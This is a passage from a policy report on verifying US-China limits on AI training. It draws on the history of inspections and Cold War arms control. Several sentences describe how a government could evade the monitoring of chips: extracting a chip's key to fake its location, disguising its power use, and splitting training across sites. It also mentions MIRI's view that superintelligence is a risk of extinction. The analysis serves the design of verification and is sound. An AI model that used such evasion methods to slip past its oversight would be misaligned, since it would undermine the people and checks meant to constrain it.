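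If monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state with perfect monitoring would know at once if its rival broke the deal and could respond exactly as it would have without one, so signing would not weaken the state.

Inspectors also learn things besides whether the state is cheating. If they learn enough, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping its side of the deal. The inspected state expects this and keeps the inspectors out. A deal is possible only if some level of openness would expose cheating without endangering the inspected state.

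Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at the presidential palaces and the offices of the agency that had hidden the programmes. That agency also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

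The case is a warning for AI. If China refused to let American inspectors into a data centre, Washington might conclude it was hiding a forbidden training run, even if Beijing was worried about what else the inspectors would see.

The problem can also arise between friends. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were easy for spies and journalists to spot. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because it feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had revealed it, France would have had reason to doubt the British guarantee it relied on against German attack.

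Coe and Vaynman also study the Cold War, and calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore matters, but three cases are too few to show how often it is the main obstacle. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman attribute much of the domestic opposition to the same problem, since a government can rarely accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

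### Why AI is a hard technology to inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they looked at two more specific features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two look alike. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because close inspection of a widely used technology also reveals much that inspectors didn't come to check.

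Nuclear technology has only the first difficulty. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. However, nuclear plants are separate from most military and industrial activity, so they learn little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which made an attack less likely.

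Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found that states almost never managed to limit those that are both hard to identify as military or civilian and built into many other systems, such as cyber weapons and drones. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone". Inspectors would have to examine an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military or civilian, and because AI will be part of so many other systems, such inspections could reveal secrets about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technologies instead of which ones they possess, although a state can then usually respond only after the harm has happened.

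This is a strong argument against an agreement that requires inspectors to decide whether an AI system is military, but a weaker one against a limit on training, which would apply to every large model whatever its purpose. Inspectors would need to know only how many advanced chips each country had and whether anyone was using them for forbidden training, not whether a model belonged to an army or a bank. Counting chips is somewhat like counting battleships, but finding out how the chips are being used is closer to the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

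### What inspectors could check

Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while nuclear goods under comparable controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start immediately with simple methods. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also track new chips from the factory.

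A less intrusive method would locate chips without anyone entering the building. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and estimate its location from how long it took to reply. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a violator may not need a single huge building. An agreement might therefore have to cover small data centres, even those with only a few thousand chips.

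Checking what known chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat part of that work to check the record. They would need a computing centre that both countries trusted not to leak the results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could also measure the chips' electricity use, but a government trying to cheat could probably disguise the pattern.

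One promising idea is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers to its users, but not the much larger amounts of data that many groups would have to exchange to train a new model together. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but would not have to read any code.

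Another idea is to attach a sealed processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, or control which other chips that chip could connect to. If someone tampered with the seal, the device would destroy the chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

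A sealed device that reported only whether a country was complying would act as a neutral inspector. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the conflict between openness and security, but each state would have to believe that it had not been infiltrated by the other. The states would have the same doubt about the device. The H200 sales raised Chinese fears of tampering, and a processor built for monitoring would probably raise more. The two countries would need to work together to inspect its design, or perhaps to make it.

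Scher and Thiergart say that the great majority of these methods need years of research and development, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore need the most intrusive inspections. The harm from exposed secrets would be greatest now and would fall once engineers had built devices that reveal less.

Waiting can also make inspection harder. As algorithms improve, developers can build a given model with fewer chips, so inspectors have to detect smaller and smaller activity. Nobody knows whether monitoring technology will improve faster than methods of evading it.

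### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

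The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover training on a scale that companies had already reached. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips there. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the monitoring, and the coalition would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

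Scher and colleagues wrote the plan for countries that do not trust each other, and the United States and China would each conduct their own checks. But they acknowledge that the monitoring could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They accept both drawbacks because they consider the race far more dangerous. A government that thought disaster unlikely would judge the same inspections differently.

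The research restrictions seem harder to verify than the limits on training. Inspectors can count chips, but an idea for a better algorithm has no physical form to inspect, and a scientist working for a determined government may not be free to speak to a foreign interviewer. Whistleblowers would probably also face greater danger in China than in the United States, so the same whistleblower programme could be less effective there.

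### Plans that assume political will

These proposals focus more on what governments could do if they wanted an agreement than on why they would want one. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume "substantial political will". Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better. That may happen, but governments can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about how likely it is or who should make concessions.

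Belfield's plan offers more of an incentive, because countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. But he expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among American allies, and his plan for a US-led AI project leaves agreements with adversaries until last. This approach would let countries practise inspections on their allies first, but it does not show that China would accept rules those allies had already written.

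The political scientist Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that much discussion of arms control is about technical problems, such as how to prove compliance without helping spies. He asks the earlier question of why adversaries negotiate at all. A good inspection system cannot answer that question, but Scher and Thiergart note that reliable verification has sometimes helped bring agreements about, and a president may be more willing to negotiate if he can tell Congress how he would detect cheating.

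Governments can begin this work without an agreement. Many of the methods would also help them enforce their laws on their own companies, so each could develop and test them at home without trusting anyone abroad.

### Whether intrusive monitoring needs friendly relations

Vaynman's theory in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) conflicts with Wright's view that close monitoring needs better relations. She has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that extensive monitoring tends to appear between adversaries who have become less sure of each other's intentions. States that expect each other to cooperate can often manage with informal arrangements. If they begin to have doubts, they may sign a formal agreement, but they need only light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that are sure a rival will cheat sign nothing. An agreement becomes worth the risk only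 if something makes them less sure the rival will cheat, and then they insist on strict checks.

The illustrative example shows the same pattern. If a country thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will hold back, it should race even if inspections expose no secrets. At 90%, it can hold back without inspections. At 50%, it should hold back only if there are inspections and the loss from the secrets they expose is less than 0.3. Friendly countries therefore have the least need for intrusive monitoring, although they may find it easiest to accept.

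Vaynman thinks the doubt often comes from political upheaval inside the rival state, which makes its past behaviour a poorer guide to what it will do next. Trump may have created some of this doubt in Beijing by agreeing to AI talks while promising not to slow down. If so, his unpredictability could make Chinese leaders more willing to try an agreement, though they would want strong checks on American laboratories. But upheaval can also convince the other side that no promise will last. Vaynman's theory also does not solve the problem that inspecting AI may reveal too much.

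This evidence contradicts the claim that intrusive monitoring needs friendly relations, but better relations could still make such monitoring easier to accept. The harm an inspected state suffers from exposing its secrets depends partly on how the other side intends to use them. Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors while the United States was trying to overthrow its government. If Beijing thought that Washington would use a list of Chinese data centres to choose military targets, it would object to inspections that it might otherwise tolerate. Détente could ease that fear, especially if it made an attack seem less likely.

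Better relations would do less to protect commercial secrets. Companies own today's most valuable AI systems, and a rival could profit from learning how they work even if the two governments were on good terms. Sealed processors and limited connections between chips would help more, because they would let inspectors check compliance without seeing the companies' methods.

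## What Cold War arms control shows

The United States and the Soviet Union signed more than a dozen agreements on nuclear weapons and military safety before their relationship changed fundamentally in the late 1980s. This record shows that rivals can make agreements, but it is more useful for showing which kinds they made when relations were bad and which they kept when relations got worse.

### After the Cuban crisis

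During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and messages sometimes took hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. A proposal for a direct link had failed as early as 1958 (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The Americans proposed one again two months after the crisis, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments signed the hotline agreement, their first bilateral arms control agreement.

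The hotline connected the Pentagon and the Kremlin by teleprinter, not telephone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two countries chose text so that leaders would have time to read a message carefully before answering.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too. These were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies and offered no more than three. The negotiators eventually left out underground tests and banned only the kinds of test that each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

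These two agreements give some support to Wright's hope that a near miss can push rivals to cooperate, since a proposal that had failed in 1958 succeeded within months of the crisis. But the two countries remained rivals. Both kept testing underground, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

Leaders also sometimes used the hotline to put pressure on each other. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action and warned of a "grave catastrophe". President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Neither side had used the line in the tense weeks before the war, when a warning might have helped more. Miller also quotes Henry Kissinger recalling that he helped draft a hotline message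 in 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan.

### A treaty signed during the Vietnam War

On 1 July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. At the time, the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam fighting an army that Moscow helped to arm.

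The superpowers had little trouble agreeing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it required little of them. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections. Countries that already had them promised to negotiate about disarmament, with no deadline. Washington and Moscow both opposed a West German bomb, and they didn't have to admit each other's inspectors.

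Seven weeks later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Johnson called off a summit at which he had hoped to open talks on limiting strategic weapons, and the Senate did not approve the NPT until the following March. The invasion delayed both efforts without ending either. The treaty came into force in 1970, and the superpowers kept working together on it even when relations were worse. In 1977, for example, Moscow told Washington about what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, and both pressured the South African government.

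This is the closest Cold War parallel to Bessent's plan to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. But a government that wanted a bomb needed large, rare and visible facilities, while anyone can copy an open model.

### Moscow, May 1972

The US and Soviet navies harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Their ships bumped, and their aircraft made threatening passes over ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

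The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement set rules for avoiding collisions, required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. It did not limit the size of either fleet. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records that the Americans insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. They also refused to specify how close ships and aircraft could come, and a Russian admiral was still complaining about this in 2016, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

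At the same summit, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, an introduction to Nixon's taped conversations, an interim agreement froze certain kinds of offensive nuclear forces for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences indefinitely. The two countries checked compliance with both agreements mainly by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

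SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which the Americans were ahead. The working paper *Diverting the Arms Race* concludes that the agreement spurred the competition and led to a sizeable buildup. Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement because the Vietnam War had left them short of money for a larger arms race, but they meant to keep building where the United States had the advantage.

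### Kissinger's linkage

Nixon took office in 1969 intending to practise linkage. He told his cabinet secretaries that Soviet leaders should not enjoy cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. Moscow wanted arms talks, trade and acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. In return, Nixon wanted Soviet help ending the Vietnam War and settling the conflict in the Middle East. The State Department's Office of the Historian names linkage as one of the main methods that Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, used to pursue détente.

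Linkage had mixed results. Strategic arms talks opened in November 1969, although Moscow had not delivered a settlement in Vietnam. Moscow probably could not have delivered one, because North Vietnam made its own decisions. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam launched a large offensive with Soviet weapons. Linkage worked better over Berlin. West Germany would not ratify a treaty that Moscow badly wanted until the four powers occupying the city had settled its status, and they reached an agreement in 1971. Moscow could deliver that agreement, and the treaty and Berlin's status were closely related.

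Linkage could also have prevented the Moscow summit. Two weeks before it, Nixon mined Haiphong harbour, through which Soviet supplies reached North Vietnam. The mining gave Brezhnev a strong excuse to cancel, but he received Nixon anyway. A State Department history of the summits (Noring, Mabon and colleagues, 1985) places the mining among the preparations for the meeting.

Brezhnev's decision to go ahead with the summit looks like compartmentalisation, which supports the case for narrow cooperation, but he also had reasons beyond arms control. West Germany's parliament was about to vote on its treaty with Moscow. Nixon had also visited Beijing in February, and cancelling the summit might have pushed the United States closer to China. Advocates of broad engagement can fairly argue that Moscow protected the arms agreements because it had much else to gain from détente.

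In 1974 Congress tried a cruder form of linkage by making normal trade terms depend on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement, and emigration fell. Soviet leaders might have met the demand quietly, but once it was public, meeting it would have looked like giving in.

### What the invasion of Afghanistan interrupted

In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal ceilings on long-range missile launchers and bombers. Détente was already fading, and Senate approval was in doubt. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside, and senators never voted on it.

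Carter's officials mostly tried to keep arms control separate from Soviet behaviour elsewhere. The Senate's role made this difficult, because a treaty needs 67 votes and senators can vote against it for any reason. A hostile act abroad can therefore prevent ratification of a treaty that the president still wants. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement avoided this problem because neither needed Senate approval.

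Both countries largely kept to SALT II for years, although the US Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan called the treaty fatally flawed when he ran for president in 1980, but once in office he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In 1985 the US Navy retired a missile submarine as a new one entered service, to stay within the treaty's limits. Reagan accused Moscow of violations and abandoned the limits in 1986.

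The naval agreement's meetings barely survived the same crisis. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how Soviet ships and aircraft harassed an American landing ship, the Harlan County, in the Barents Sea in April 1980. The Americans counted eight violations in about two weeks. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow in May. The delegation went after a legal adviser at the Pentagon argued that the Soviets might respond to a postponement by treating the agreement as broken and demanding new terms, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the harassment.

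The Americans irritated their Soviet hosts by skipping the lavish social programme. Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet delegations to the United States had toured New York and Newport when relations were better, but the 1981 delegation was taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia.

The two navies kept working together under the agreement anyway. In 1983 John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said it had "worked very well". He said that a pattern of harassment stopped after the Americans complained at the annual meeting, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Moscow complained. The number of incidents had fallen substantially over the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

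*Beyond Competition*, a Chinese perspective published by the Wilson Center, gives a less favorable account of the agreement. It argues that both governments cared about their own strategic and tactical advantage, and that the agreement changed the form of their competition without easing tension. Both accounts can be right, because advocates of narrow cooperation claim only that it reduces collisions between ships, not that it makes rivals friendlier.

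The annual review may be a better model for AI than the hotline. It gave officers who understood the ships a regular chance to discuss what had gone wrong. The published terms of September's AI incident channel include no similar review.

### Inspectors at the missile factory

American and Soviet negotiators began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981. Reagan proposed that both sides give up all of them. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, urged Reagan to propose this partly because appearing to pursue arms control would help persuade Congress to fund new weapons. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe.

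When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, he at first tied a deal on intermediate-range missiles to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. A summit in Iceland failed over the issue in October 1986, and four months later he dropped the condition. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

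The treaty allowed inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Washington had once demanded the right to inspect almost any site, but it backed away when Moscow seemed ready to agree, because the same rule would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American facilities. Both governments still had secrets to protect even as relations improved.

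The 1987 INF Treaty is the best Cold War evidence for the view that demanding agreements need better relations. It brought inspectors to missile factories, which the détente of 1972 had not been enough to achieve. Jervis wrote in 1991 that obstacles that had been enormous under Brezhnev had vanished under Gorbachev, and he gave more credit to changes inside the Soviet Union than to clever negotiating or new technology. Still, the two countries were moving towards rapprochement but had not reached it when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan, and the Cold War had not ended.

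Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty banned, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Perkovich suggests that countries sometimes cheat because they have come to think a treaty no longer suits the military balance, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. Continued inspections might have caught the violation sooner, but they could not have made Russia want to keep the treaty.

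### New START and the war in Ukraine

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, dates from 2010, when President Barack Obama was trying to repair relations with Russia. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and two exchanges of data, as described in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

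Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases, he claimed with Western help, and he said it was absurd for Americans to expect to inspect them. His complaint may have been an excuse, but it expresses the same fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors will help an enemy choose its targets.

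Russia said it would keep to the limits anyway and continue to warn the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Without inspections, the United States could not be sure that Russia was keeping to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024.

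In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

Bad relations with Moscow were only one reason. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported. Trump wanted China to join a new treaty. China refuses to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have, as The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) explains.

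### Which agreements lasted

| Agreement | Relations at signature | What the two sides agreed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Easing after the Cuban crisis | A direct text link between leaders | They improved it in 1971 and again in 1984, when relations were bad |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Easing after the Cuban crisis | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water; no inspections | Neither superpower resumed atmospheric tests |
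| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Hostile, during the Vietnam War | To stop the spread of nuclear weapons; inspections in other countries | The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed US approval, but the treaty survived |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Détente | Rules for ships and aircraft; annual reviews | Reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Détente | A five-year freeze on some offensive forces | Both sides kept observing it after it expired in 1977 |
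| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Détente | Limits on missile defences, with no end date | It survived a Soviet violation; the US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Détente fading | Equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers | The Senate never voted; both sides largely observed it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Improving quickly | The destruction of a whole class of missiles; on-site inspections | Inspections ended in 2001; Russia later cheated and the US left in 2019 |
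| New START, 2010 | An attempted "reset" | Ceilings on strategic weapons; on-site inspections | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 |

Communication and safety measures survived bad relations better than intrusive limits did. The two governments agreed in 1984 to add fax machines to the hotline, during one of the worst periods in their relations since the Cuban missile crisis. American and Russian naval officers reaffirmed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Naples in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea and after several close encounters between their forces (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*, 2016). They met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Winkler thought that the full-scale invasion of Ukraine could justify withdrawing from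 such agreements, but that the negotiators had intended them to prevent missteps at just such a time.

The same pattern appeared within New START. Inspections stopped first, then data exchanges, and the numerical limits lasted longest. Moscow's final offer would have kept the limits without verification.

The test ban, SALT I and SALT II needed no inspectors. Each side checked compliance mainly with satellites and other equipment it ran itself, so the other government could not stop the checking by refusing visas. Whether an agreement depends on good relations may therefore have more to do with how much daily cooperation it needs than with whether it limits weapons.

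There are two reasons for caution. First, a measure may survive because keeping it requires almost nothing of either side, so its survival doesn't prove that it helps. The hotline lasted, but leaders sometimes used it to threaten each other. Second, some agreements ended while relations were fairly good. Reagan gave up the SALT II limits six weeks after the summit in Iceland, as he and Gorbachev were getting closer to a deal. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because he wanted missile defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, even though Russia was complying with the treaty and the two governments were cooperating against terrorism.

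### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is futile because the hostility that makes countries want it "is the very reason why arms control must fail" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*). On this view, countries that expect to fight each other will not give up useful weapons. Once they no longer expect to fight, they can agree easily, but by then the weapons hardly matter. Arms control is therefore "either impossible or unimportant". Gray called this the arms control paradox and found it in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as well as in the nuclear agreements.

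Harold Brown, who had to defend SALT II as Carter's defence secretary, reached part of the same conclusion. He later said that the political relationship drove arms control "much more than the other way around". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which Payne helped to found, adds that a government that expects talks to improve relations will hesitate to punish cheating because it wants to protect the talks.

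In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies Gray's argument to China. He thinks Beijing wants to replace the United States as the leading power and will not accept limits on the forces it needs to do so. Yet he favours regular communication with rivals, as long as the United States does not let it become negotiation. He is writing about nuclear weapons, but someone with the same view of AI could support a hotline and an exchange of testing methods.

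Perkovich replies that relations affect restraint, but pursuing restraint can also help improve relations. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable notes that even critics had to admit the talks reduced suspicion and helped each side understand the other. This effect is plausible but hard to prove. The détente that produced SALT I collapsed within eight years, and Gorbachev's reforms had causes that had little to do with arms control.

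Hostility makes some agreements more valuable without making them impossible. A collision between American and Soviet destroyers would have been far more dangerous in 1983 than in 1993, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement mattered most when relations were worst. Both navies gained from it at once without giving up any ships. Schelling and Halperin had this kind of common interest in mind when they wrote about cooperation between enemies.

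Gray could exclude rules of good seamanship from significant arms control because they limit no weapons, but then his paradox would not cover hotlines, incident rules or shared safety tests either, which are most of what Washington and Beijing have discussed on AI. If he called every agreement between enemies insignificant, the paradox would be true by definition.

Gray's argument is harder to answer on limits, where SALT II is probably the best counterexample. The treaty allowed no more than ten warheads on a land-based missile, and the largest Soviet missile could have carried many more. Moscow kept to this limit, which had real military value to the United States, through six years of open hostility. It may have had no plans to exceed the limit. Even so, a country can accept a limit on a rival's terms when it fears an unlimited race more, and Gray's two categories don't cover that case.

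His argument holds up best for on-site inspections of weapons. The superpowers did not accept those on a large scale until Gorbachev had changed what each side expected of the other. They were still rivals when they signed the INF Treaty, and the treaty was important because the missiles it eliminated could have reached their targets in minutes. The best time to make such an agreement may be while a hostile relationship is improving, as Vaynman's work on uncertain adversaries would also predict.

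### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nine agreements are not much evidence, and they are not independent, since three came from a single summit. The table also includes only negotiations that succeeded. Miller mentions a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack that one historian called an exercise in "futility and frustration", and the attempt to ban underground tests in 1963 failed over inspections. Adding all the failures would make hostility look like a greater obstacle.

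Rough equality also helped the superpowers agree to ceilings in 1972, when neither was far ahead in overall nuclear strength. Without it, the weaker side may stay out, as China's refusal to join nuclear talks shows. In 1963 Beijing denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly. Chinese complaints today that AI rules could make an American lead permanent are similar. Hotlines and incident rules do not depend on equality, so a gap in AI strength matters mainly for agreements on limits.

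Governments owned their missiles, so when Nixon agreed to a freeze, he could order the Pentagon to carry it out. But private companies build frontier AI in both countries, and Trump would need new laws or a lot of persuasion to make American companies keep a promise he made to Xi. Wright points out that AI rules would also go out of date faster than limits on missiles. A negotiation as long as SALT II's, which took nearly seven years, could produce rules that were already outdated.

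The most serious difference may be that AI is harder to monitor from outside. The Cold War limits that survived bad relations were mostly those that satellites could check. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model. Perkovich thinks that governments cannot verifiably limit cyber capabilities at all. If AI is similar, there may be almost no useful limits that work without inspectors. The United States and China would then have to go almost directly from hotlines and safety rules to the inspections that the superpowers accepted only under Gorbachev. Sealed monitoring devices would narrow that gap if both sides could trust them.

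The United States and the Soviet Union traded little apart from American grain. Carter cut grain sales to punish the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but American farmers objected so strongly that Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981. The United States and China depend on each other for far more, including the chips and minerals that AI needs. Each can do the other more economic harm and has more to lose from a complete break, but they also have many more disputes that could spill into talks on AI. The Soviet record cannot show which effect is stronger, because the American and Soviet economies were barely connected.

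## What happened to US-China cooperation when relations worsened

Since 2022, several serious disputes between the United States and China have tested whether their security talks could continue. Whether they did depended largely on the subject of the dispute. Beijing cut off military and arms control talks over Taiwan, but it usually answered American chip controls and tariffs with trade measures of its own.

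### August 2022: Pelosi in Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China, which claims the island, began large military exercises around it, and on 5 August its Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures against the United States. China cancelled telephone talks between regional military commanders, the regular defence policy talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement under which officers from both countries review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, criminal legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

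Most of these dealt with a danger or nuisance that both countries shared. The maritime meetings exist to prevent collisions, and the exercises had just made collisions more likely. A government concerned only with its own safety would have kept the meetings. The American and Soviet navies kept their annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so rivalry did not make Beijing's decision inevitable.

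Beijing seems to have chosen subjects that Washington cared about more than Beijing did. Fentanyl made with Chinese chemicals was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, Biden had made climate change a priority, and the Pentagon had been asking for more contact with Chinese officers. Beijing did not include ordinary trade with the United States.

Three weeks later, on 26 August, Chinese regulators agreed to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect the work of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. They had resisted this for more than a decade, partly on national security grounds. Without inspections, a 2020 American law would have forced many Chinese companies off US stock exchanges. The board's inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board said it had been able to inspect fully for the first time.

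So the two governments could still agree on audit inspections after they had stopped discussing ship collisions. The comparison with AI is limited, because audit papers are less sensitive than a frontier model and China faced a large, certain loss if it refused. Most AI proposals don't include a penalty of this kind, though Belfield's plan to make chip imports conditional on certified regulation does.

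Climate talks resumed first, after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. Military talks did not resume until after their next meeting, in California in November 2023, where they also agreed to resume cooperation on drugs and to hold the AI talks that took place in Geneva. In return for the drug cooperation, the US Commerce Department within days removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist, where it had been since 2020 over alleged abuses of Uyghurs. Beijing had complained that the listing stood in the way of work on drugs, so the removal was a successful case of issue linkage.

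| What stopped | Reason | When it resumed | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | November 2022 | Biden and Xi met in Bali |
| Drug cooperation, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | January 2024 | Biden and Xi met in California; the US lifted a sanction |
| Defence policy talks, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | January 2024 | The California meeting |
| Maritime safety meetings, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | April 2024 | The California meeting |
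| Regional commanders' calls, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | September 2024 | The California meeting; a visit to Beijing by Biden's national security adviser |
| US secretary of state's trip, February 2023 | The balloon | June 2023 | Meetings between senior diplomats |
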